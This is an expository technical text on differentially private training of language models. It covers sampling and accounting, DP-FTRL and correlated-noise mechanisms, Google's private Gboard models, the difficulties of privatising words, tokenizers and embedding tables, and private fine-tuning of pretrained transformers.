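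Dropping examples from batches that exceed the maximum size B slightly breaks the independence that the accountant relies on. This adds at most T · (1 + e^ε) · Ψ to δ, where T is the number of steps and Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds B. Ψ falls very fast as B grows. With about 37 million training examples, ε = 5, five epochs and an expected batch size of 65,536, setting B about 3.5% above the expected size keeps the addition below a hundred-thousandth of δ. With an expected batch size of 1,024, B has to be about 30% above it.

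Chua and colleagues tested the method on the Criteo dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. With the same amount of noise, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling gave models of about the same quality. They then gave the shuffled runs the least noise that their true guarantee could possibly require. With that noise, shuffling did worse than Poisson sampling at small ε and slightly better at large ε. Correct accounting therefore costs little accuracy if the engineer also changes the sampling. (Without any noise, Poisson sampling did worse, probably because it leaves about 37% of the examples unused in a single epoch.)

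### Adding noise to running sums

Truncated Poisson sampling does not help with phones, because a phone joins training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the number of such phones changes with the time of day. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the keyboard model of Ramaswamy and colleagues had no formal privacy guarantee, because a strong one would have required choosing phones uniformly at random.

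*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), an algorithm that works for data in any order. In gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, the current parameters are the starting parameters minus the learning rate times the sum of all gradients so far. The algorithm therefore needs accurate running sums, but the individual gradients can be very noisy.

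There are two simple ways to make running sums private. One is to add independent noise to each gradient, as DP-SGD does, but the sum after 1,000 steps then contains 1,000 noise draws. The other is to add one noise draw to each running sum. However, the first gradient is part of all 1,000 sums, so the sensitivity is √1,000 times as large, and the standard deviation of the noise must be too. In both cases, the variance of the noise on the last sum is 1,000 times that on a single private gradient.

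DP-FTRL does better by adding noise to partial sums arranged in a tree. For a run of eight steps, the tree has 15 nodes: the eight single gradients, the four sums 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the two sums 1–4 and 5–8, and the total 1–8. Each node gets its own noise once. At each step, the server does the following:

1. It computes the clipped gradient at the current parameters and enters it in the tree.
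2. It adds noise to every node that this gradient completes.
3. It adds up the fewest nodes that together cover all steps so far.
4. It divides this noisy sum by a constant, λ, and subtracts the result from the starting parameters. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ.

| After step | Nodes in the running sum | Noise draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 2 |
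| 4 | 1–4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 2 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 1 |

Each gradient is part of four nodes. The third, for example, is in nodes 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. If its length is C, removing it changes each of the four nodes by C, so the sensitivity is √4 · C = 2C and the noise on each node needs four times the variance. The running sum has a noise variance of 3 × 4 = 12 after step 7, compared with 7 for independent noise, and 4 after step 8, compared with 8. With so few steps, the tree hardly helps. With 1,024 steps, each gradient is part of 11 nodes and a running sum needs at most ten, so the variance is at most 110, compared with more than 1,000 for independent noise by the end.

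This calculation assumes the attacker knows exactly which step used Anna's data, so the guarantee does not need random sampling to hide that step.

In tests on three image datasets and on next-word prediction for Stack Overflow posts, Kairouz and colleagues found that at every privacy level, DP-FTRL outperformed DP-SGD without amplification by sampling. It also outperformed DP-SGD with amplification at larger ε, but needed somewhat more computation to match it at smaller ε.

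### How often one phone may take part

The calculation above assumes that each person's data enters the tree once. If Anna takes part in steps 1 and 2 of the eight, her data changes nodes 1 and 2 by up to C each, and nodes 1–2, 1–4 and 1–8 by up to 2C each. The sensitivity is then √14 · C, about 3.7C. If she takes part in steps 1 and 5 instead, six nodes change by up to C each and only node 1–8 changes by up to 2C, so the sensitivity is √10 · C, about 3.2C.

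The conference version of the paper by Kairouz and colleagues understated the privacy loss of training with a single tree over several epochs, because it did not account for one person contributing to the same node more than once. The corrected analysis raised the ε above which DP-FTRL beats amplified DP-SGD in long training runs. One alternative is to start a new tree for each epoch and add up the privacy losses.

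The guarantee thus depends on how many times a phone takes part and on the smallest number of rounds between two of its turns. The server can control both without choosing phones at random, because a timer on each phone keeps it out for a set period after each turn. The number of users limits the gap between turns. With 4.21 million phones in Spain and 6,500 in each round, the smallest gap cannot exceed about 647 rounds. In practice, a one-day timer produced a gap of 313 rounds, and a six-day timer produced 526.

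### Cancelling earlier noise

The tree is one example of a larger family called matrix mechanisms. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, begin with a simpler member. At step t, the computer adds fresh noise z_t to the gradient g_t and takes away a fraction λ of the noise from the step before (this λ is not the constant in DP-FTRL):

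g_t + z_t − λ · z_{t−1}

After n steps, most of the noise in the running sum has cancelled, and what remains is

z_n + (1 − λ) · (z_1 + … + z_{n−1})

The cancellation has a privacy cost, because an attacker who knows the scheme can partly undo it. Adding λ times the previous output, λ² times the one before that, and so on, removes all the noise except z_t and leaves

g_t + λ · g_{t−1} + λ² · g_{t−2} + … + z_t

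Anna's gradient now affects many of these sums, with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. The squared sensitivity of all the sums together is at most C²/(1 − λ²), so the fresh noise has to be larger.

The cancellation more than makes up for the larger noise. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.99, the variance of the fresh noise must be about 50 times as large as with independent noise, but only about two draws' worth of it remains in the final sum. The sum's variance is about 100 units instead of 10,000, so its typical error is a tenth as large, although the error in each single gradient is ten times larger. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to √n instead of n, and more elaborate cancellation reduces it further.

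To describe every such scheme at once, one can write the running sums as A · G. G is a table with one gradient per row, and A is a square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Splitting A into a product U · V gives a mechanism that adds independent noise Z to V · G and multiplies the result by U:

U · (V · G + Z) = A · G + U · Z

The longest column of V determines the sensitivity, and the rows of U determine how much noise ends up in each running sum. Setting V to the identity matrix gives DP-SGD. The tree corresponds to a V with one row for each node. Designing a mechanism then means searching for the U and V that leave the least noise for a given privacy guarantee.

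But accurate running sums do not guarantee a good model, so *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) analyses the final loss directly. It measures privacy by ρ, the parameter of a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which requires the Rényi divergence of every order a to be at most ρ · a. A smaller ρ means more privacy, and the Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²).

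Their simplest case is estimating the average of a stream of numbers by gradient descent with learning rate η. The extra loss due to privacy is proportional to η/ρ with independent noise. With the best correlated noise, it is proportional to

η² · ln²(1/η) / ρ

Ignoring constant factors, the second is about a fifth of the first at η = 0.01 and about a twentieth at η = 0.001. The best scheme subtracts about half of the noise from one step back, an eighth from two steps back, a sixteenth from three steps back, and ever smaller shares of older noise.

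For linear regression, Choquette-Choo and colleagues proved that the advantage of correlated over independent noise can grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The advantage comes from directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The gradient there is too weak to pull the parameters back after noise has moved them, so independent noise accumulates, while correlated noise can be partly canceled in later steps. The regression result ignores clipping and assumes that training continues forever on new data. The comparisons also leave out the privacy DP-SGD gains from random sampling, so they matter most where sampling is impossible.

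### Google's keyboard models

Xu and colleagues used DP-FTRL with tree noise to train more than twenty language models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. The models cover English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, with separate versions for some countries. Some suggest the next word, and others rank the candidate words while someone types. All are small recurrent networks of the kind McMahan and colleagues used in 2017, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

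Each round used at least 6,500 phones, and training took 430 to 3,600 rounds. The noise on each tree node had a standard deviation of seven times the clipping norm. Xu and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the 2017 accuracy estimates on more than three keyboard tasks. Training with 500 phones per round and noise of 0.54 times the clipping norm gave final quality about the same as, or slightly worse than, training with 6,500 phones per round and noise of 7 times the clipping norm.

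The privacy unit is one device, so the guarantee is user-level only for people who type on a single phone. The table lists some of the next-word models and how each one's accuracy changed from that of the model it replaced.

| Country | Phones (millions) | Rounds | Most turns per phone | ρ | Change in accuracy | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | +12.5% | word-sequence counts |
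| Britain | 2.38 | 980 | 4 | 0.48 | +7.7% | word-sequence counts |
| Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | +7.8% | word-sequence counts |
| United States | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | +0.1% | neural, not private |
| Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | +0.3% | neural, not private |
| India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 6 | 1.14 | +0.4% | neural, not private |

In the three countries where a private neural network replaced a non-private one, people picked its suggestions about as often as before, with changes between −0.39% and +0.19%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the private models had first trained on public web pages, which shortened training by about 1,000 rounds in one test. The models that rank candidate words reduced the share of words people corrected by 0.7% to 2% and raised typing speed by 0.3% to 0.8%.

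For these ranking models, Xu and colleagues also report ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which ranges from 5.13 in Russia to 9.56 in Portugal and is 9.01 for four of the seven models. At ε = 9.01, the definition allows an attacker's suspicion to rise from 1% to 99%. The figures exclude the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning. For two next-word models, cryptography hid individual updates from the server, which could access only their sum, but this made training notably slower.

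Better cancellation has since reduced ε. One matrix mechanism, BandMF, cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for a production model with all other settings unchanged. However, it requires choosing the number of rounds and the gap between a phone's turns in advance, but the actual gap depends on when phones are available. It also has to store hundreds of vectors as large as the model. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, replaced it with BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), a mechanism that needs about four such vectors, called buffers. In each round, the server subtracts a weighted mix of the buffers from fresh noise and uses the result as that round's noise. It then shrinks every buffer by a fixed factor and adds the noise it just used.

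On the Stack Overflow task at ε = 2, accuracy was 22.54% with the best version of tree aggregation, 23.21% with BandMF and 23.13% with BLT using three buffers. For the Indonesian keyboard model, switching from tree aggregation to BLT lowered ε from 9.29 to 3.93, while accuracy went from 5.80% to 5.87%.

By May 2025 Google had replaced every Gboard language model trained by federated learning with a differentially private one. The guarantees vary widely, with ε = 1.23 for the ranking model for Brazil, 2.74 for the one for Indonesia, 4.84 for an English one and 11.58 for the Spanish model for Mexico. At ε = 1.23, seeing the model can raise the odds that a particular phone took part by a factor of at most 3.4, but at 11.58 the limit is more than 100,000.

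## Why discrete text is harder: words, vocabularies and embeddings

DP-SGD and its relatives add noise to lists of numbers, and the arithmetic is the same whether a list came from a photograph or a text message. But text differs from images because a word can't change by a small amount. If every pixel in a photograph of a cat gets 1% brighter, it still shows the same cat. A program can only keep a word such as "benign" or replace it with another, which may well be "malignant".

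### Adding noise to the words themselves

The most direct way to protect text is to randomize it before anyone collects it, as the respondents in the drug poll randomized their answers by flipping a coin. This is called local differential privacy. Each person's text counts as a separate dataset, so any two texts are adjacent.

When the vocabulary is large and ε is small, local privacy rarely allows a word to stay unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the randomizer leaves a word w unchanged with probability p. Local privacy then requires that every other word, such as "the", turn into w with probability at least p/e^ε. The probabilities of all possible outputs for "the" add up to 1, so the values of p for all 10,000 words add up to at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the average probability that a word stays unchanged is therefore at most about 1 in 3,700.

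Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, therefore used a weaker notion, metric privacy, which came from work on hiding people's locations. It requires that

Pr(M(x) = y) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr(M(x′) = y)

where d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs. Similar words must be hard to tell apart, while unrelated ones may be easy to tell apart. The distances come from public word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. For each word, the program does the following:

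1. It looks up the word's embedding.
2. It adds a random vector, with long vectors less likely than short ones. The likelihood of a vector falls in proportion to e^(−ε · length).
3. It outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result.

At a setting that left the average word unchanged in 50 of 1,000 runs, "hockey" became "futsal" or "broomball". When the average word was unchanged in 100 runs, "hockey" became "football" or "lacrosse", and when the average was 300 runs, "hockey" became "nhl" or stayed the same.

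The ε in this scheme is not comparable with the ε of DP-SGD. The random vector has an average length of n/ε, where n is the number of entries in an embedding, so 300-entry embeddings need six times the ε of 50-entry embeddings for noise of the same length. Feyisetan and colleagues do not claim a guarantee in the classical sense. They also designed the method for users who each submit a single word.

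### What a sentence of twenty words costs

The sentence "My doctor in Leeds told me on Monday that the tremor in my left hand is a sign of Parkinson's" has 20 words. If a program randomizes each word separately, with an ordinary local guarantee of ε = 1 per word, the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities for its words, so the factors e^ε multiply too.

| Words in which two sentences differ | Total ε | Factor |
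|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 5 | 148 |
| 20 | 20 | 485 million |

The bound in the first row applies to an attacker trying to tell whether the last word was "Parkinson's" or "arthritis". An attacker trying to tell which of two people wrote the sentence can compare entire texts, so the bound in the last row applies instead. To keep the total at ε = 1, each word could have only ε = 0.05, and the average word would then stay unchanged about once in 9,500 attempts.

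Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, argue that metric privacy obscures this growth by counting it in the distance instead of in ε. The distance between two sentences is the sum of the distances between their words, so longer sentences are further apart and may leak more at the same ε. If corresponding words are 5 apart and ε is 10, the probability of an output can differ by a factor of up to e^50 for one word and e^1,000 for twenty. Whether a writer puts "today" at the beginning or end of a sentence reveals the same stylistic habit in a short sentence as in a long one, but the definition allows more leakage for the long one.

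The output also always has as many words as the input, so an attacker who sees 20 words knows that the original had 20. The definition gives no protection between sentences of different lengths. The program picks each replacement without regard to the others, which leads to grammatical errors. In a test by Mattern and colleagues, 17.3% of replacements at ε = 8 changed the type of word, for example from a noun to an adjective, which is three or four words in a sentence of 20.

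They then tested how well the method hides authorship, using film reviews by ten prolific reviewers. One classifier predicted the author and another predicted whether the review was favourable. They trained both on text randomized in the same way, as a competent attacker would. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Reviews | Author identified | Opinion identified |
|---|---|---|
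| Original | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Noise on words, ε = 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Noise on words, ε = 6 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 10 per word | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 0.05 per word | 0.62 | 0.40 |

At ε = 10, the noise removed about a quarter of the useful signal but hardly any of the signal identifying the author. An attacker whose classifier was trained only on original reviews scored 0.28 at the same ε, so testing with only this weaker attacker would have made the text seem more private than it was.

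For the paraphrases, GPT-2 rewrote each review, choosing its words at random with a limit on how strongly it could prefer any of them. This also gives a local guarantee that weakens as the number of words grows. But the scores barely changed when ε per word fell two-hundredfold, so almost all the protection came from the rewriting rather than from the randomness that the guarantee measures.

*A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues, 2024) compares seven word-level methods. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes metric privacy as the predominant notion in this area and examines another weakness: a large language model can use the surrounding words to guess what the noise replaced. In the example, "doctor", "tremor" and "hand" would reveal a lot about the original last word even if the noise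 had changed it to "Alzheimer's".

### Why noise on gradients avoids this

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients computed from the text, not to the text itself. A gradient consists of numbers, so a small change to it alters the training step only slightly, much as a small change to a pixel alters an image.

Clipping also removes the multiplication by 20. If the sentence about the tremor is one training example, DP-SGD clips its whole gradient to length at most C, and it would do the same for a 200-word sentence. The noise is much smaller too, because DP-SGD adds it once to the sum of a batch's gradients. If 10,000 people each added noise of that size to their own contributions, the noise on the sum would be 100 times as large.

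DP-SGD requires trusting someone with the raw text or the users' updates, and it produces a model instead of a document that people can read. It doesn't directly help a hospital that wants to share its doctors' notes themselves.

### The vocabulary also comes from someone's text

A language model needs a fixed list of tokens before training starts. The 2017 LSTM used a dictionary of whole words and treated everything else as one "unknown" token. Most current models use pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to choose the pieces, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a collection of text into a new token, until the list is long enough. Frequent words become single tokens, and the model can spell any other word from pieces.

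Either list is computed from data, and without noise it has no privacy guarantee. Suppose a dictionary includes every word that occurs at least 100 times, and the name of a rare drug occurs 99 times without Anna's emails and 100 times with them. The name is in the dictionary if and only if her emails were in the data. No finite ε allows that, and clipping the gradients and adding noise to them afterwards does not fix it.

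Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, used this to attack byte-pair tokenizers. They trained tokenizers on random halves of 4,133 websites and tried to tell which sites each had seen. They scored each site by how much of its text was encoded with tokens that rarely appear in tokenizers trained on other random halves. With 80,000 tokens the AUC was 0.750, and with 200,000 it was 0.875. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack on the largest tokenizer identified 37% of the sites in its training data. Larger vocabularies leak more because they include rarer strings, which a single site can make frequent enough to be included. One person's emails would usually be harder to detect, though, because they contain much less text than a whole website.

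Simple defences helped only in part:

- Discarding all tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times left the AUC at about 0.77 for the largest vocabulary. A minimum of 256 lowered it to 0.59 but removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens.
- Choosing the merges at random, with frequent pairs more likely, left it at 0.71 however much randomness Jain and colleagues used. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), which proposed this defence, does not claim differential privacy for it, because one dataset can contain many copies of the same pair.
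- Limiting how much each site could contribute brought the AUC close to guessing, 0.523, with 12,000 tokens. With 200,000 it was 0.725.

None of these is a formal guarantee. Jain and colleagues did not test a tokenizer built from noisy counts, which is the obvious candidate.

### Finding frequent words privately

The standard recipe limits how many words each person contributes, adds noise to the number of people who contributed each word, and publishes only words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. Suppose each person contributes one word, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the threshold is 50. A word that only Anna used has a true count of 1, so its probability of being published is about 5 in 10 million. The slack δ must be at least this large. For words that other people also used, the noise hides whether Anna did.

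Words used by far fewer than 50 people almost never make the list. If each person contributes many words, the noise has to grow. Building the list also adds to the privacy loss from training. For simplicity, McMahan and colleagues skipped this step in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* and took their dictionary from other text.

Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*, measured what such outside text costs. They trained LSTMs with 14 million parameters on Reddit and Stack Overflow posts, with noise intended to give user-level privacy at ε = 2. With a dictionary of 10,000 whole words taken from Wikipedia, 13% of the words on Reddit were unknown and the model predicted 17.7% of words correctly. With a dictionary from the users' own posts, 5.5% were unknown and accuracy was 24.1%. The difference of 6.4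 points is many times the 0.13 points that McMahan and colleagues had attributed to noise in 2017. (Their dictionary came from web pages and message boards, presumably a better match for Reddit than an encyclopedia.)

Byte-pair tokens reduced the loss in accuracy to 0.3 points on Reddit and 0.6 on Stack Overflow. A tokenizer that matches the text poorly splits words into more tokens, which leaves the model less context for each prediction. The perplexities below are per word so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

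| Text used to build the tokenizer | Tokens per word, Stack Overflow | Perplexity, Stack Overflow | Perplexity, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.41 | 124.6 | 276.5 |
| Private counts of users' words | 1.29 | 115.9 | 274.2 |
| Text generated by a private model | 1.23 | 108.7 | 257.7 |
| Users' own posts, no privacy | 1.24 | 108.2 | 256.9 |

The private counts used a local method that required an additional ε of 8 per user, and they helped little on Reddit. The method in the third row required no additional ε. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model privately with the Wikipedia tokenizer, generated text from it, and built a new tokenizer from that text. The model can spell words it has no token for, so it can learn a word like "covid" from users and produce it often enough for the new tokenizer to include it. Generating text from a private model is post-processing, so the privacy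 guarantee still holds.

They also switched tokenizers in the middle of training, initializing each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that spelled it. Switching after 1,000 of the 5,000 rounds was too early, because the model had not yet learned enough about the users' words, and switching after 4,000 left it too little time to adjust.

The ε of 2 assumes a population of 10 million users, but the Stack Overflow data has 342,000. With 20,000 users per round, the models in these experiments had a much weaker guarantee, although the comparison between tokenizers is still informative.

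Large developers have taken the simpler route of reusing an existing tokenizer. *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, uses the same non-private tokenizer as Google's Gemini models. Its guarantee therefore covers the training sequences but not the text used to build the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary reduces the harm from a mismatched tokenizer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the Wikipedia tokenizer raised perplexity on Stack Overflow by 15% with 10,000 tokens and by 8% with 100,000. But a larger vocabulary also requires a larger embedding table.

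### Noise on rows that nobody used

An embedding table has one row per token, and the model looks up the rows for the tokens in a text. In each training step, the gradient is exactly zero for every row the model did not look up. A person who contributes 1,600 words can use at most 16% of the rows in a table with 10,000 rows, and usually far fewer because common words repeat.

DP-SGD has to add noise to every row of the embedding table, because otherwise the unchanged rows would show which words were absent from the batch. In the 2017 LSTM, the table held 71% of the parameters and received the same share of the noise (measured by squared length). Each round added noise of 0.003 to each entry, which amounts to a vector of length 0.03 for a row of 96 numbers. The model fixed the length of every row at 1, and independent noise reaches that length after about 1,200 rounds. Training took 5,000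 rounds, so a row that received only noise would lose its meaning well before the end.

Adding noise to every row of the embedding table also slows training. Ordinary training software updates only the rows that a batch used, and some of Google's chips have special hardware for this. Noise requires updating the whole table.

Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, proposed two remedies. The simpler one, DP-FEST, chooses the most frequent tokens before training, either from public text or with a private count, and trains and noises only their rows. The other, DP-AdaFEST, chooses anew in every step:

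1. For each example, the program marks which rows have a non-zero gradient. It clips this list of marks, adds up the lists and adds noise with multiplier σ₁.
2. It keeps the rows whose noisy count reaches a threshold and sets the gradient of all other rows to zero.
3. It clips each example's remaining gradient and adds noise with multiplier σ₂ to the rows it kept.

This is private word discovery again, repeated for each batch. The two noisy results together cost as much privacy as a single one with noise multiplier

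σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Choosing the rows uses little of the privacy budget. A row's count is a single number, whereas its gradient has hundreds of entries, so the count can tolerate much more noise. The best results came with σ₁ at five or ten times σ₂. When σ₁ is five times σ₂, σ is 0.98 · σ₂, so the gradient needs only about 2% more noise than in DP-SGD for the same ε.

Ghazi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 50,000 tokens, to classify the sentiment of film reviews at ε = 1. Compared with DP-SGD, their method noised 15 times fewer embedding entries at a loss of 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and 54 times fewer at a loss of 0.5 points. For a model with 250,000 tokens, on another task, the factors were 17 and 65. On advertising data, where tables can have millions of rows, a combination of both methods reached a factor of a million. These are mainly savings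 in computation, since accuracy exceeded that of DP-SGD only occasionally. (They calculated ε for Poisson sampling but shuffled the data, so the true ε is probably higher for both methods.)

### What tying the two tables does

All this assumes that the model uses the table only to look words up. Many models, like the 2017 LSTM, also use it to predict the next word instead of keeping a second table, which is called tying. *VaultGemma* ties its table of 256,128 rows of 1,152 numbers, which holds about 295 million of the model's billion parameters.

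Predicting tokens makes the gradient dense, because the model gives every token some probability and the loss falls if the probabilities of the wrong tokens fall. At every position, each row of the output table therefore gets a gradient equal to its token's probability times the model's output vector, plus another term if the token is the correct one. If the input and output share one table, the first step of DP-AdaFEST would mark every row as used. Ghazi and colleagues did not run into this in their language experiments because they classified reviews, which does not involve predicting words.

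Tying also complicates clipping. Efficient software computes the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient itself, a refinement of Lee and Kifer's idea called ghost clipping. It computes the squared length for each part of the model and adds them up, which is correct only if the parts are separate parameters. A tied table receives one gradient from looking words up, g_in, and one from predicting them, g_out, and the squared length of their sum is

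‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2 · ⟨g_in, g_out⟩

where the last term is positive if the two point in similar directions. Suppose their lengths are 0.6 and 0.8 and C = 1. The software computes a length of 1 and clips nothing. If both point the same way, the true length is 1.4, so the example contributes 40% more than the noise allows for and the stated ε is wrong. If they point in opposite directions, the true length is 0.2, and a smaller C might shrink the gradient for no reason.

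El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, know of no way to compute the last term without building the gradients, which takes the memory that ghost clipping was meant to save. (A safe shortcut exists. The true squared length is never more than twice the sum of the first two terms, so software could use that upper limit and accept some unnecessary clipping.)

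One study compared GPT-2 and a smaller version of it with tied (shared) and untied (separate) input and output embedding tables. The models did three classification tasks by generating a word such as "positive". Under DP-SGD, the untied models were up to 4.74 percentage points more accurate and used over 60% less memory. Untying gives GPT-2 roughly 39 million more parameters and therefore more total noise, so this is another case where a larger model did better in private training. It also reverses a standard design choice, since tying often improves a model in ordinary training. But the texts were at most 128 tokens long, and the models were small and had already learned English. The results are only weak evidence about training from scratch, where the tables have to learn what words mean.

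### One clipping norm for a thousand predictions

A CIFAR-10 image has one label, so the model makes one prediction for it. The model makes about a thousand predictions on a training sequence of 1,024 tokens, but DP-SGD sums or averages their gradients and clips the result once. The sequence's gradient therefore has norm at most C, however much the model could learn from it.

To see how much this can matter in a simplified case, suppose each prediction's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part of length 0.1 that all text shares, plus a remainder whose direction is unrelated from one prediction to the next. Averaging over predictions shrinks the remainder. We can compare one sequence of 1,024 tokens with the same text cut into eight sequences of 128, with C set to 0.1.

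| | One sequence of 1,024 | Eight sequences of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder after averaging | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Length before clipping | 0.105 | 0.133 |
| Shared part after clipping, per sequence | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Shared part, total | 0.096 | 0.60 |

Splitting the 1,024-token text into 128-token sequences makes its useful contribution about six times as large, while the noise on the sum stays the same. The sampling rate also stays the same if the engineer splits the whole dataset this way. Some of this gain is only apparent, because the privacy unit has shrunk from the whole text to one short sequence. The text now consists of eight records, so by the rule for groups of records, ε = 2 for each sequence can mean ε = 16 for the whole text. Real gradients agree more in some passages than in others, so the factor of six is only illustrative.

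*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats sequence length as a quantity to choose, along with batch size and the number of steps. It also describes the noise-batch ratio as a better guide than the noise multiplier to how well a model learns. *VaultGemma*'s developers shortened their sequences to 1,024 tokens and used the computation this saved for larger batches. With about 518,000 sequences per step, the noise on each entry of the average gradient is roughly a millionth of C.

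De and colleagues made each image's clipped gradient more useful by first averaging the gradients of sixteen altered copies. Text has no alteration as simple as flipping an image, since deleting one "not" can reverse a review, and a faithful paraphrase requires another model. Averaging over the many predictions in a sequence has some of the same benefit, because it also cancels whatever is peculiar to one position.

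Another response is to protect only some of the tokens. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, point out that most of an email may identify no one, yet DP-SGD treats all of it as equally secret. They limit the guarantee to the sensitive parts, and their recurrent models predicted text better than models with the full guarantee. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) also argues that tokens need different amounts of protection. But somebody has to decide in advance which tokens are sensitive. A filter that marks disease names would protect "Parkinson's" in the sentence from Leeds and leave the doctor and the tremor in the left hand unprotected.

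## Private transformers: fine-tuning public models and training from scratch

A model that has learned a language from public text has much less to learn from private text. Pretraining on public photographs had helped private image classifiers in this way, and in 2021 two teams showed that public pretraining also works for transformers, the networks behind almost all current large language models. In a transformer, each position in the text draws directly on other positions, whereas an LSTM passes a state from word to word. The smallest transformers in these studies had roughly 100 times as many parameters as the 2017 LSTM, and many researchers expected noise to ruin models of that size.

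### Why size looked like a problem

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C, then adds noise with a total length of about σC√p, where p is the number of parameters. According to *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), the growth of this noise with p was widely believed to explain the poor results of private training on large models.

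The smallest GPT-2 has about 125 million parameters. With a noise multiplier of 0.6, batches of 128 and a clipping threshold of C, DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6C/128, about 0.0047C, to each entry of the averaged gradient. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of parameters, about 11,000, gives a length of about 52C for the whole noise vector, while the averaged gradient has a length of at most C.

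As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, however, almost all of that noise lies in directions unrelated to the gradient. Along the gradient, its standard deviation is still 0.005C, regardless of how many parameters the model has. The harm from the remaining noise depends on how sensitive the model is to small random changes.

Measuring noise by its length also overstates its effect on a single layer. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, so Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, measure noise by how much it can stretch an input. Noise with standard deviation 1 in a 1,000 by 1,000 table has a length of about 1,000, but it can stretch an input by a factor of only about 63, which is √1,000 + √1,000. Gradients concentrate in a few directions, so they affect the output far more than noise of the same length.

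### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Li and colleagues tested the belief by fine-tuning pretrained models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. One task was to turn table entries about restaurants into sentences, with about 42,000 training examples. BLEU measures how closely the output overlaps with sentences written by people, on a scale from 0 to 100. All private rows are for the smallest GPT-2 at ε = 8.

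| What DP-SGD trained | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All parameters, starting from the pretrained model | 63.2 |
| Small low-rank additions to the pretrained model | 63.4 |
| Only the top two layers of the pretrained model | 26.9 |
| All parameters, starting from random values | 24.2 |
| All parameters of the pretrained model, without privacy | 69.5 |

Pretraining raised the score by 39 points. Training only two layers did far worse than training all parameters, so reducing the number of trained parameters did not help by itself. Training all parameters still scored 61.5 at ε = 3.

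The private models scored best with large batches, a large learning rate, and a clipping norm small enough to shorten almost every gradient. They did considerably worse with the small batches and small learning rate used in ordinary fine-tuning.

The form of the task also affected accuracy. The usual way to build a classifier from a language model is to attach a new output layer, which starts from random parameters and has to learn from noisy gradients. Li and colleagues instead added "It is" and a blank to each film review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" for the blank. The model had already practiced filling in blanks during pretraining, so it had less to learn, and accuracy rose by three to five percentage points.

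Some of the earlier evidence against large models came from faulty experiments. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) first got 53.1% accuracy when they privately trained all 125 million parameters of RoBERTa-Base on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Li and colleagues got 83.3% with the same model and task. They traced the lower score to a bug in how the code mixed high- and low-precision numbers, and Yu and colleagues then confirmed that full-precision arithmetic and larger batches remove most of the difference.

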